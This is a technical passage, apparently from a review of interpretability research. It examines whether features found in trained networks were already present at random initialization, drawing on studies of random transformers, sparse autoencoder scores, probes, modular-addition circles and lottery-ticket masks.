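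Untrained language models have given even weaker results. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in small sets of neurons, both in three trained language models and in randomly initialized copies of them. Each candidate feature is scored from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation) and counts as discoverable at 0.75. Of 175 candidates, none reached 0.75 in the random copies of Qwen and Gemma, and 11 did in the random copy of Mistral. A second search, without predefined concepts, found one "feature" in the random Mistral, which fired on "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". The random copies still averaged above 0.6, which the paper attributes to similarities between the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens (words or parts of words).

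### Readable features from random transformers

Searching neurons one at a time would miss a feature spread over many of them, and sparse autoencoders are meant to find such features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on random versions of the same models. Some random versions had the original starting weights, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

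A language model read excerpts of text that strongly activate a direction from an autoencoder and wrote a description of the direction. It then used the description to judge whether the right words were highlighted in other excerpts, and the direction's score measured how accurate those judgments were. The scores for random and trained transformers were often similar, especially for the larger transformers.

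A control suggests that the scores came from each word having a consistent embedding. Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time it appeared, and scores fell nearly to chance. The random transformers still had a consistent embedding for each word, and random layers don't destroy that consistency. If the input is a combination of a few features, x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then a random weight matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same few features active. An autoencoder trained on these activations can therefore find a direction for the word "dog", and the description "the word dog" will predict very well when that direction is active.

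That direction needn't respond to "puppy" or "spaniel", so it may detect a word and not a concept. Heap and colleagues measured the difference with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of a direction's activation that falls on token i. A direction that fires on one token has H = 0, and a direction that fires on many has a high value. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random models it was usually lower and didn't rise with depth.

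A high score for features from an untrained network is poor evidence that concepts exist at initialization. The words come from the text, the autoencoder learns from 100 million tokens of it, and a detector for a single word can score as high as a detector for an idea. The same result makes such scores weaker evidence that a *trained* network has learned concepts, although Heap and colleagues don't deny that it has. They also note that scores separated random from trained models better when the models were small, and that earlier work on one-layer transformers found a clear difference.

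Reproducibility may be a better test. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also get high scores, but their features don't recur when the autoencoder is trained from another seed. Scores can mislead even on a trained model. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, autoencoders with parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audited six standard measures of autoencoder quality and found that scores on two of them can fall as the autoencoder trains.

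### What a probe can decode

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on a randomly initialized BERT's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews predicted whether the sentiment was positive or negative better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The paper recommends also running every probe on a randomized copy of the network, and crediting the trained network only with the difference between the two results.

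Baek and colleagues' face detection also depended on a probe, a classifier trained on the random network's responses to 40 faces and 40 other pictures. The classifier did nearly as well with 465 face-selective units as with the whole layer. But a classifier also succeeded with only the units that preferred other categories, so information about faces was available without the face units.

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used masks as probes. They froze BERT's weights, then trained a mask over its neurons together with a classifier on top. If the mask mostly selects knowledge already there, it should work much better on the trained BERT than on a random one. They compared the trained model with a copy that kept its word embeddings but had random encoder layers above them, and with a fully random copy. The scores are out of 100.

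| Task | Trained BERT | Random encoder, trained embeddings | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parsing sentence structure | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Finding names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

Tagging performance drops least with a random encoder because many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the word itself gives most of the answer. The random encoder does far worse at parsing, which depends on how words relate to one another. The masks had more than 55,000 entries to adjust (768 neurons in each of 72 matrices), but choosing among so many random neurons still didn't produce a good parser. This fits the earlier theoretical result that selecting whole neurons is weak.

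On the trained BERT, Cao and colleagues got high accuracy on tagging and parsing with a much smaller mask, which took only 72 bits because it could keep or delete only whole matrices. The classifier on top was also trained, but 72 bits can't hold much grammar, so most of what the mask selected must already have been in BERT. The masks for trained BERT also concentrated in particular layers, with tagging lower than parsing, while those for the random encoder were spread evenly. Masks can therefore reveal existing features, and in this case they revealed little grammar in the random layers beyond what the words supplied.

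### Tasks that run on random layers

An untrained network's output depends on its activations, but seldom in a way that answers a question. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that small, randomly initialized language models keep predicting the same token when given random sequences, in one case 58.5 times as often as if predictions were spread evenly across tokens. This strong bias is present before training and is unrelated to any concept.

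Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested what random layers can do when the network around them gives them suitable inputs. They froze a transformer's two middle layers at their random values and trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, and the output layer, which turns the final activations into predictions. One task was addition modulo 199, where the count returns to zero after 198, so 150 + 60 = 11. In another, the network had to look up the value that followed a given marker earlier in the sequence. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and width is the number of activations per token.

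| Task | Embeddings and output trained, width 1,024 | Embeddings and output trained, width 16 | Only output trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Looking up a value | 100.0 | 7.5 | 17.7 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100.0 | 26.6 | 27.3 |
| Checking parentheses | 100.0 | 87.3 | 92.3 |

Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random layers already implement these tasks, given the right choice of how to encode the inputs and outputs. As with supermasks, a lot can depend on that choice. For modular addition, the trained parts contain about 400,000 parameters, and there are only 39,601 possible sums. With random embeddings, a trained output layer got 0.4 percent of new sums right, no better than guessing. With trained embeddings, the numbers from 0 to 198 lay around a circle, as they do in fully trained networks. The trained embeddings contained the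 feature that tracks a number's position on the circle, and the random layers combined two positions.

The parentheses task gives stronger evidence that the random layers contribute. It has only four tokens, so their embeddings and the output layer contain about 8,000 numbers, and training those alone gave perfect accuracy. The lookup task also produced a recognizable mechanism, in which attention in one layer linked each value to its marker and attention in the next found the requested value. In both tasks, the network's output depends on computation by random weights.

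The random layers supply general machinery for matching and combining tokens. A transformer with random layers did poorly at learning arbitrary facts. Given random pairs of numbers with an arbitrary answer for each pair, it memorized 4.5 percent of the answers, while a fully trained transformer memorized 80.5 percent. On simple children's stories, a transformer with random layers and a width of 512 predicted text about as well as a fully trained one of width 32. The random transformer's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense. Recognizing a dog or a past tense takes a lot of specific knowledge about dogs or English, which random layers don't have.

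These networks aren't lottery tickets either. In the modular addition network, ten directions accounted for 73 percent of the variance in the embeddings, while the ten most variable neurons accounted for under 3 percent. Training had concentrated the activations in a small subspace spread across nearly all the neurons, without selecting a sparse subnetwork. When Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings to make random layers imitate other small transformers, the error rose sharply as the targets grew from 12 to 32 dimensions. They leave open whether ordinary training develops the mechanisms they found in random layers or builds different ones.

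## Modular addition, where starting weights help decide which features survive

Zhong and Andreas's random layers could add numbers modulo 199 once training had arranged the numbers' embeddings in a circle. Researchers have also tracked individual features throughout training more closely in modular addition than in any other task. The features have a known mathematical form, so researchers can measure the strength of each one in the random starting weights and see which ones remain after training. The results are the clearest support so far for the precursor claim.

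### Numbers on circles

The task is to compute a + b mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols, so it has to learn from examples how the numbers relate.

Networks that learn this task usually place the numbers on circles. On the circle of frequency k, the number t has the coordinates

(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p))

Adding the angles of a and b gives the angle of a + b, and because a full turn leads back to the starting point, numbers that differ by p have the same angle. With p = 59, successive numbers lie 6.1 degrees apart when k = 1 and 30.5 degrees apart when k = 5. For k = 5, the order around the circle is therefore 0, 12, 24, 36, 48, 1 and so on. Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle, which leaves (p − 1)/2 different circles when p is an odd prime, or 29 for p = 59. Each circle is a simple kind of concept feature,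 a pair of directions that represents a number's position at one frequency.

One circle is enough in principle, but it barely separates neighbouring answers. Suppose a candidate answer's score is the cosine of its angular distance from the correct one. On the circle with k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.994. Averaging the scores from k = 1 and k = 5 lowers the best wrong score to 0.928. Several circles together therefore separate the answers better, but the task doesn't favour any particular ones. Multiplying every number by k keeps the addition table correct and turns the first circle into the k-th, so something other than the task must determine which circles the network uses.

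### Which circles survive

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the starting weights help determine which of several equally useful features survive. They gave each of 59 numbers an embedding of 128 random values and passed the embeddings of a and b to a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They trained the embeddings and the network together, with strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step.

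To measure how much of circle k an embedding contains, they computed

Fₖ = Σₙ e^(−2πikn/p) Eₙ

where Eₙ is the embedding of the number n. They called ‖Fₖ‖² the circle's signal. A random embedding contains a little of every circle, in nearly equal amounts. For random values like theirs, the signals have a standard deviation of only about 9 percent of their mean, so the strongest of the 29 typically starts a little under a fifth above average and makes up about 4 percent of the embeddings' total variation. After training, three to five circles had substantial signals and the others had shrunk almost to zero.

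Ding and colleagues then trained 50 networks from the same random embedding, each time randomizing the data and the weights of the other layers. They repeated this for ten embeddings. The share of runs in which a circle survived had a correlation of 0.85 with the circle's initial signal.

That correlation describes survival rates over many runs, and the outcome of a single run is harder to predict. Circles also survived more often if their signals held up well in the first four steps, so the researchers trained a linear classifier on both measures. It told survivors from losers with 83.8 percent accuracy. But if three to five of 29 circles survive, always predicting failure would be right 83 to 90 percent of the time. The classifier's accuracy is therefore unimpressive unless the researchers gave it equal numbers of survivors and losers.

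Their interventions are more convincing. They strengthened or weakened one circle in a random embedding, left the other circles alone, and trained the network. A circle that started much stronger than the rest survived in nearly every run, and one that started much weaker rarely did. The starting weights therefore causally affect which features the network ends up with.

Starting weights alone don't determine which circles survive. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues built starting embeddings with two strong circles and 27 others whose signal was only 10⁻⁶. The strongest circle always survived, and the second survived more often the stronger it was. But training sometimes revived one of the 27 weak circles, so a circle doesn't need a strong precursor to survive.

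The researchers also ran a test that resembles the search for a winning ticket, with circles in place of weights. They trained the network from a random embedding and noted which two circles ended up strongest. Then they returned to the same random embedding, erased everything except those two circles, and trained again. The network learned the task using only those two, and faster than it had from the full embedding. When they kept two randomly chosen circles instead, training brought others back until at least three survived. As with iterative magnitude pruning, the researchers had to finish a training run before they knew what to keep.

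The amount of initial signal affected a circle's chances of surviving. Ding and colleagues also measured how closely each circle's initial projection resembled a true circle, and found no clear evidence that a closer resemblance improved its chances. These results fit the precursor claim better than the pre-existence claim, because they don't require a finished circle at the start.

### A race inside each neuron

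He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how training can enlarge even a lead of less than a fifth. They used p = 23 and a single hidden layer of 512 neurons, with no separate embedding. Each neuron has one incoming weight for every number and one outgoing weight for every possible answer.

After training, each neuron's weights followed a wave of a single frequency k:

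incoming weight for number j = α cos(2πkj/p + φ)

outgoing weight for answer j = β cos(2πkj/p + ψ)

Here α and β are the sizes of the two waves, and φ and ψ are their phases, or how far each wave is shifted. In every neuron, ψ was twice φ. The reason can be seen in a simplified neuron that adds its weights for a and b and squares the sum. Squaring produces the wave cos(2πk(a + b)/p + 2φ), among other terms. If the outgoing weights also have the phase 2φ, the neuron contributes a signal that peaks at the answer a + b. The other terms are noise, which largely cancels when the network sums the outputs of many neurons with different phases.

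Before training, a neuron's random weights are a mixture of all 11 frequencies. Each frequency has its own α, β and misalignment D = 2φ − ψ, an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. While the weights are small, He and colleagues found that each frequency in each neuron approximately obeys

dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt = p α² cos D

dD/dt = −p (4β − α²/β) sin D

If D is less than 90 degrees from zero, cos D is positive and both waves grow. Beyond 90 degrees, they shrink at first. If the waves start at equal sizes, the third equation moves D towards zero, after which growth speeds up. Larger waves also grow faster relative to their size, because α's growth rate depends on β and β's depends on α.

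No frequency appears in another's equations, so at this stage the frequencies don't interfere with one another. They are in a race, and the winner is the one that takes off first. A simpler equation, used here only as an illustration, shows the effect:

dx/dt = x²

Its solution is x₀/(1 − x₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/x₀. Two quantities that start at 0.011 and 0.010 develop as follows.

| Time | Started at 0.011 | Started at 0.010 | Ratio |
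|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 0.092 | 0.050 | 1.8 |
| 90 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 11 |

Under ordinary exponential growth, dx/dt = x, the ratio would stay at 1.1. The equations for a neuron approach the squared form once D is near zero and the waves have grown, because α² is then close to 2β² and the second equation becomes dβ/dt ≈ 2pβ². In a real network, the weights don't grow to infinity, because the equations hold only while the weights are small.

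He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, where each frequency's ticket is its initial size and misalignment. They proved it only for the case where all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, and the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. They used simulations to show that a larger initial size also helps a frequency win. The proof also assumes very small starting weights, neurons that square their inputs, and training on every possible pair of numbers, but networks with ReLU neurons ended up with the same single-frequency pattern.

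In the sequel *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to other operations on finite sets. They proved that when the order of the two inputs doesn't matter, the initially dominant frequency wins with probability one. They also proved that a neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the frequencies.

### Which neuron, or which feature

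The two experiments bear on different parts of the precursor claim. In the network with 512 neurons, all 11 frequencies were present after training, and the starting weights determined only which neuron carried which frequency. In Ding's network, most of the 29 circles disappeared, and the starting embedding influenced which ones remained. Two such networks with different seeds can solve the same task with different features.

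Width probably explains part of the difference. Suppose each of M neurons ends up with one of 11 frequencies, independently and with equal chances. The average number of frequencies that no neuron carries is

11 × (10/11)^M

This comes to 4.2 for ten neurons, 1.6 for twenty, 0.09 for fifty and practically zero for 512. Each neuron is another chance for a feature to appear, so with enough neurons every feature appears in at least one. By this calculation, luck would determine which features a very narrow network has, but in a wide network it would determine only which neurons have them.

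Another difference is that all the neurons in Ding's network read the numbers from one shared embedding. Weight decay shrinks each circle there as a whole, and a circle that disappears from the embedding is lost to every neuron. More room again preserved more features, with more circles surviving as Ding and colleagues increased the embedding from 16 to 128 values per number.

### Pruning that happens during training

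Networks that learn modular addition often grok, meaning that they fit the training examples long before they get new ones right. When He and colleagues trained a network on three quarters of the pairs, with weight decay, it first memorized them. It got the training pairs right, as well as test pairs that reversed a training pair, such as 5 + 9 for 9 + 5, but failed on the rest. By then each neuron already had a leading frequency, mixed with remnants of the others. Weight decay then removed the remnants while the leading frequency kept growing, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply.

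This somewhat resembles the selection claim, because ordinary training removes most of what each neuron started with and keeps one component. Each component is a wave across all the neuron's weights, so cutting a neuron down to one frequency leaves nearly every weight in place, and no sparse mask describes what was selected. A sparse subnetwork may form in other cases. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work in which Merrill and others found a sparse subnetwork that generalized alongside a dense one that memorized.

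Sager and colleagues' own experiments show that the choice of neurons depends on more than the starting weights. They trained pairs of networks on addition modulo 31, giving both members of a pair the same starting weights and the same data. One network learned by a standard method. For the other, they rescaled the gradients in the first hidden layer so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size. To measure how many of the layer's 256 neurons were in use, they calculated

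effective number of neurons = (Σaⱼ)² / Σaⱼ²

where aⱼ is the overall size of neuron j's outgoing weights. This equals 256 if all the neurons have equally large outgoing weights and 1 if only one neuron has any.

The network used about 154 neurons with the standard method and about 254 with the modified one, and these counts varied little between seeds. Both networks placed the numbers on circles. Test accuracy was 99.8 percent for the standard network and 97.6 percent for the modified one. Nearly all the standard network's neurons were in use when it first fitted the training data, and that number fell during the delay before the network generalized.

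Thériault's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2024/2025), reports a related effect in a different kind of network, trained to imitate another network of the same type. When it had more hidden units than it needed, only some of them came to match those of the network it was imitating. Thériault suggests this as a toy model of the lottery ticket hypothesis. In both studies, training settles on part of an oversized network. But Sager and colleagues could keep almost every neuron in use from the same starting point, so the random starting weights alone don't determine which part that will be.

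### A circle in the random embeddings

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, with 256-dimensional embeddings. After training, the numbers formed a circle along the two directions in which their embeddings varied most. When the researchers projected the starting embeddings onto the same two directions, much of the circle seemed to be there already. They concluded that part of the structure had existed at initialization and that training essentially pruned away the other dimensions. On this reading, the winning tickets are directions in the embedding space.

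A circle of this kind is easy to find in random numbers. Ding and colleagues point out that if the embeddings have at least p dimensions, some projection of random vectors gives a perfect circle. To find the horizontal axis q, one solves

Eₙ · q = cos(2πkn/p)  for every n from 0 to p − 1

For Liu's network this is 53 equations with 256 unknowns, so even random vectors allow many solutions. The vertical axis is found in the same way. The equations can also be solved for other right-hand sides, so the same vectors also contain a circle with the numbers in shuffled order and the outline of a dog drawn with 53 dots. Supermasks raise the same problem, because almost any pattern can be found by someone who can choose where to look.

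Liu and colleagues, however, took their directions from the trained embeddings rather than fitting them to the starting ones. This doesn't necessarily make the result more surprising, because a trained embedding is the starting embedding plus the changes from training, and the starting part alone can produce the circle.

Each direction of greatest variation is a weighted sum of the trained embeddings, in which a number's weight is its position along that direction. It therefore contains a weighted sum of the starting embeddings, Σₘ cₘEₘ, where cₘ is the position of number m on the trained circle. Projecting the starting embedding of number n onto this sum gives

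Eₙ · Σₘ cₘEₘ = cₙ‖Eₙ‖² + Σₘ≠ₙ cₘ (Eₙ · Eₘ)

Random vectors in 256 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the terms in the last sum are small. If the random values have a variance of 1, the first term is about 256 times the number's position on the circle, and the error is typically about 82. A blurred circle appears even though the starting vectors had no circular arrangement. Training adds further terms, which could blur or sharpen the circle.

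One could check this by placing the numbers around a circle in random order, adding that circle to random embeddings, and repeating the projection. The shuffled circle should then seem to have been there from the start. Without such a control, Liu's result is weak evidence for the pre-existence claim.

Random embeddings can still be useful. When Ding and colleagues froze them and trained only the rest of the network, test performance improved sharply once the embedding had more dimensions than there were numbers to embed. The later layers could then use the random vectors, but they still had to learn from examples how to combine them, much as a mask must be trained to pick useful weights out of a random network.

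### From circles to dogs

Chance has an unusually large influence on which features survive in modular addition, because the features are almost interchangeable. He et al. built networks of 128 neurons by hand, using different sets of frequencies. With a single frequency, the average loss was 1.64, and it varied by only about 0.02 depending on which frequency they used. When features fit the data about equally well, a tiny difference in the starting weights can determine which ones survive.

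With photographs, unlike modular addition, some features are more useful than others. A dog detector reduces the errors of a network that has to label dogs, while a detector for an arbitrary arrangement of pixels doesn't. In the dx/dt = x² illustration, suppose the data make the second quantity grow 20 percent faster, so that dx/dt = 1.2x². It still starts at 0.010, behind the first quantity's 0.011, but it now takes off at time 83, before the first does at 91. A modest advantage from the data is enough to cancel the head start. Luck should therefore matter most where a network has several nearly equivalent options, such as which neuron will respond to dogs, or whether to rely on ears or muzzles when either would do.

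Training runs can learn different features even when those features aren't perfectly interchangeable. In 2023, Chughtai and others studied operations more complicated than addition, including some whose possible features differ in size and complexity. Sager and colleagues report that the networks varied from run to run in which features they learned and in what order. These were still small mathematical tasks with a known list of possible features.

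No such list exists for photographs. The formula for a circle depends only on the numbers being added, so Ding and colleagues could measure all 29 circles before training began. A dog feature in a late layer depends on the layers below it, which also start out random and change during training, so the direction that tracks dogs at the end may not represent anything meaningful at the start. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis was possible because the features of modular addition are so well understood, and that extending it to more general models will take much more work. The equivalent experiment on an image classifier would be to find a faint response to dogs in the random weights, strengthen it by hand, train the network, and see whether its dog feature forms there more often.

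## Attempts to define a lottery ticket for features

Two papers from May 2026 apply the lottery ticket idea to features. One uses small networks that evaluate logical formulas, another setting where researchers know in advance which features a network needs. It defines a ticket by the patterns that a mask leaves in these networks. The other paper describes a "feature lottery" among the directions of a sparse autoencoder.

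### Clauses written in signs

The formula task comes from earlier work. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks to evaluate formulas such as

(x₃ and x₁₁) or (x₉ and x₁₃) or (x₂ and x₆) or …

Each variable is 1 for true or 0 for false, and each bracket is a clause. The formula is true if at least one clause has all its variables true. A single neuron can compute a clause, since ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − 1) equals 1 when both variables are true and 0 otherwise.

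Adler and colleagues trained one network with 16 neurons to learn only eight clauses, so each clause could have had its own neuron. Gradient descent instead spread each clause across several neurons. The inputs x₃ and x₁₁, which belong to the same clause, both had positive weights into neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. They call such a set of neurons a code. Codes can overlap, and neuron 4 also responded to three other clauses. When x₃ and x₄, which belong to different clauses, are both true, they reinforce each other only at neurons 0 and 4, so the false signal is much weaker than the true one from x₃ and x₁₁.

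Some neurons, including neuron 3, have a negative weight to the output, so their activation counts as evidence that the formula is false. Neuron 3 has positive weights from x₃ and x₄, so it fires when both are true and offsets the false signal. Its weights from x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs, so a true clause hardly activates it.

This is superposition in a network that had more neurons than it needed. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping codes because they far outnumber non-overlapping ones. They also observed the codes forming gradually from random initial weights.

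### A ticket made of sites

The formula paper of May 2026 uses clauses of four variables and looks for what a winning ticket preserves. The network gives each variable an embedding, which the first layer then reads. The researchers study the product

C₁ = W₁C₀

where C₀ holds the embeddings, one column per variable, and W₁ holds the first-layer weights, one row per neuron. Each entry of C₁ measures how strongly one variable pushes one neuron up or down. They call this matrix the network's feature space.

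A site is one neuron paired with one clause. It has four entries in C₁, one for each variable in the clause. Training drives many sites towards particular sign patterns, called codes. The code is + + + + on a neuron with a positive output weight, and three minuses and one plus, in any order, on a neuron with a negative output weight. Presumably, as with neuron 3 above, the second pattern arises because the minuses keep the neuron inactive when the whole clause is true.

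The distance from a site to a code is the number of signs that would have to change, called defects. The pattern + − + + is one defect away from + + + +.

A mask deletes entries of W₁, not of C₁, and every deletion changes a neuron's response to all the variables at once. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3, and a clause's four variables have these embeddings:

| Variable | Embedding | All weights kept | Without 0.3 | Without 0.5 |
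|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 1, 1, −1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| C | 1, −1, 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| D | 1, −1, −1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With all its weights, the neuron is one defect away from + + + +. Deleting 0.3 produces the exact code, while deleting 0.5 leaves two defects, even though the starting weights are the same. The researchers therefore warn against describing a ticket as a finished sparse circuit that was already present in the initial weights. They find an approximate pattern that the mask has helped to shape.

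Their formal definition takes the trained dense network as its reference. A site is visible under a mask if two things hold once the remaining weights are back at their starting values. Its signs must be within r defects of a code that the trained dense network has for the same clause, on any neuron. The remaining weights must also contribute at least some minimum amount towards that code. A set of sites P is then a feature-space lottery ticket if there is a mask M for which

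- ‖M‖₀ ≤ S‖W₁‖₀, so that M keeps at most a fraction S of the first-layer weights;
- the sites visible under M are exactly those in P;
- E(M) ≤ E_dense + ε, where E(M) is the error after training with M held fixed and E_dense is the dense network's error.

The first and last conditions are close to the original hypothesis, without its limit on training time. Every first-layer mask meets the middle condition automatically, because it leaves some set of sites visible, even if the set is empty. Any first-layer mask that meets the other two conditions therefore yields a feature-space ticket. The definition does not require the visible sites to be the reason the network trains well, so experiments have to establish that.

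### The same number of weights, spent differently

For the main comparison, the researchers trained a dense network whose first layer had 32 neurons with 16 inputs each, for 512 weights in total. They scored each first-layer weight by estimating how much removing it would raise the loss, kept the higher-scoring half of each neuron's weights, reset those weights and retrained. They compared this ticket with a random mask of the same size and with a dense network of 16 neurons, which also has 256 first-layer weights. The figures are averages over five seeds and three kinds of embedding. The last column gives the share of the large dense network's codes that reappeared on the same neuron.

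| Network | First-layer weights | Test accuracy | Final codes that started at most one defect away | Dense codes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, dense | 256 | 0.707 | 61% | – |
| 32 neurons, random mask | 256 | 0.736 | 55% | 20% |
| 32 neurons, ticket reset to the start | 256 | 0.767 | 69% | 53% |
| 32 neurons, ticket rewound to epoch 10 | 256 | 0.769 | 79% | 54% |
| 32 neurons, dense | 512 | 0.771 | 59% | – |

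Spreading 256 weights over twice as many neurons improved accuracy even when the mask was random. The ticket's mask added another three percentage points, bringing accuracy to within half a point of the dense network's. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the averages. The ticket's mask also recovered more than twice as many of the dense network's codes as the random mask did.

The ticket and the network with the random mask ended up with similar numbers of codes, about 107 and 98, so the number of codes doesn't explain the ticket's advantage. Before training, 37 percent of all sites were within one defect of a suitable code under either mask, but under the ticket's mask, more of these were sites where codes later formed.

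It's less clear that this head start makes the ticket accurate. Rewinding to epoch 10 raised the share of codes with a close start from 69 to 79 percent, but accuracy hardly changed. Since the mask came from the trained dense network, a ticket that only relearned that network's solution would also recover many of its codes and start close to them. The experiment may therefore show, in terms of features, the same relearning that Evci and Maene and their colleagues found in image classifiers. This fits a further control, in which a mask taken from the trained dense network lost part of its advantage when the researchers gave it fresh random weights.

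### How near is near?

Four signs can form 16 patterns. One matches a given code exactly and four differ from it in a single place, so a random pattern has a 5 in 16, or 31 percent, chance of being within one defect of the code. This chance is somewhat lower if entries very close to zero count as defects. The ticket's 69 percent and the random mask's 55 percent are both well above chance. A random pattern is on average two defects away from a given code, whereas the ticket's final codes started 1.13 defects away and the random mask's 1.43.

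The dense network's 59 percent is the most useful figure here because no mask had altered its starting weights. In this ordinary random network, the sites that became codes were nearly twice as likely as chance to have started close to them. This supports the precursor claim, but it is only a correlation. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, strengthened individual circles by hand and saw them survive more often.

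Of the sites where the dense network eventually had a code, 59 percent started near it with all the weights in place, compared with 67 percent under the ticket's mask and 46 percent under the random mask. The ticket's lead over the random mask at these sites comes partly from improving the random starting point (8 points), but mostly from avoiding the damage that random deletions do (13 points).

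During dense training, some sites that started close to a code never became one, mostly on neurons with many other near-codes. A neuron uses one set of weights for every clause, so a change that completes one code can spoil another. In modular addition, by contrast, the frequencies inside a neuron barely interfere with one another early in training. The researchers conclude that closeness is necessary but not sufficient. However, about 41 percent of the dense network's final codes started two or more defects away, which doesn't support the claim that closeness is necessary.

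Even an exact code at initialization wouldn't mean much in this task. If half of the 32 neurons have positive output weights, each clause has 16 chances to get the pattern + + + +, each with a probability of one in 16, so on average one neuron per clause has the right signs before training. A concept like "dog" depends on far more than four inputs, and chance matches quickly become rarer as the number of inputs grows. If a site counts as near when at most a quarter of its signs are wrong, 31 percent of random patterns are near with four signs, about 2 percent with 20, and fewer than one in a million with 100.

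### Codes that change neurons

When the ticket was retrained, a code often reappeared on a different neuron than in the dense network. The output layer adds up the neurons' contributions, so a clause's + + + + pattern has much the same effect on any neuron with a positive output weight. Which neuron gets it depends on what else each neuron has to carry. The mask removes half of every neuron's weights, which leaves some neurons closer to a code and others further from one. A neuron that had room for the clause in the dense network may therefore no longer have it, and another neuron may now suit the clause better.

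The comparison therefore uses families of codes. A code counts as recovered if the same pattern for the same clause appears on any neuron. The tickets consistently recovered more codes by this measure than by the stricter one, especially when the formulas had many clauses. The looser measure makes sense for a claim about what the network computes, because moving a code from neuron 5 to neuron 12 needn't change the answer.

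It is also a much easier test to pass. With 16 suitable neurons and random signs, the chance that at least one of them has the pattern + + + + for a given clause is

1 − (15/16)¹⁶ ≈ 0.64

A high rate of family recovery is therefore weak evidence without a comparison to random signs or a random mask. The stricter figures, 53 percent against 20 percent, are better evidence that the ticket's mask preserves something specific to the dense network.

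Codes move between neurons, which also bears on the selection claim. The dense network and its own ticket solve the task with the same kinds of parts, but if they put the same clause on different neurons, then training the dense network was not simply training that ticket with idle weights around it.

### Choosing masks by their codes

If closeness to codes matters, selecting for it should produce good masks. The researchers ranked the sites by how close they were to a code, and in some versions by how fast they were approaching one. They then kept the weights that contributed most to the top sites. They did this at initialization and after 1 to 20 epochs of dense training.

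In most comparisons, these masks gave higher accuracy and more exact codes than established methods, including SNIP and GraSP. Their accuracy was only slightly higher than that of masks based on weight size, which caught up when the dense network had been trained for longer. The researchers' explanation is that training gradually enlarges the weights that support the codes, so weight size comes to reflect the codes.

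But this method can only be used by someone who already knows the formula, because ranking a site requires knowing which four variables form a clause. A supermask search uses labelled examples for information about the task, whereas this search uses the formula itself. The experiment shows that closeness to the right features is informative once those features are known, but with dogs the difficulty is knowing what they are.

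The experiments were also limited in scale. The networks in the main comparison had at most 512 first-layer weights, the masks removed only half of them, and even the dense network got nearly a quarter of the test examples wrong. In larger versions, with 128 to 256 neurons, nearly every way of choosing a mask gave close to the best possible accuracy, so the starting patterns made little practical difference. The researchers don't claim that the same sign patterns occur in other architectures, and when clauses shared variables, they found mixed codes that fit neither pattern. They do expect that, more generally, a mask creates a new starting point for features and training completes some of them. Testing that in a large network would require an approximate list of its features, perhaps from a sparse autoencoder.

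### A lottery in a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders also start from random weights, so one can ask when their features are decided too. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, trained one for 20,000 steps on activations from the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a language model that was already trained and stayed frozen. The autoencoder had 2,048 directions, called atoms, of which 64 could be active on any token.

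Yang scored each atom by its purity for parts of speech. To measure purity, Yang took the 100 tokens, out of 50,000 labelled ones, that activated the atom most strongly, and calculated the share that had the most common label among them. If 82 of the 100 are nouns, the purity is 0.82. Yang then ranked all the atoms by purity at various points in training and correlated each ranking with the final one.

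| Step | Share of training | Correlation with final purity |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.2% | 0.03 |
| 178 | 0.9% | 0.06 |
| 261 | 1.3% | 0.16 |
| 464 | 2.3% | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.41 |
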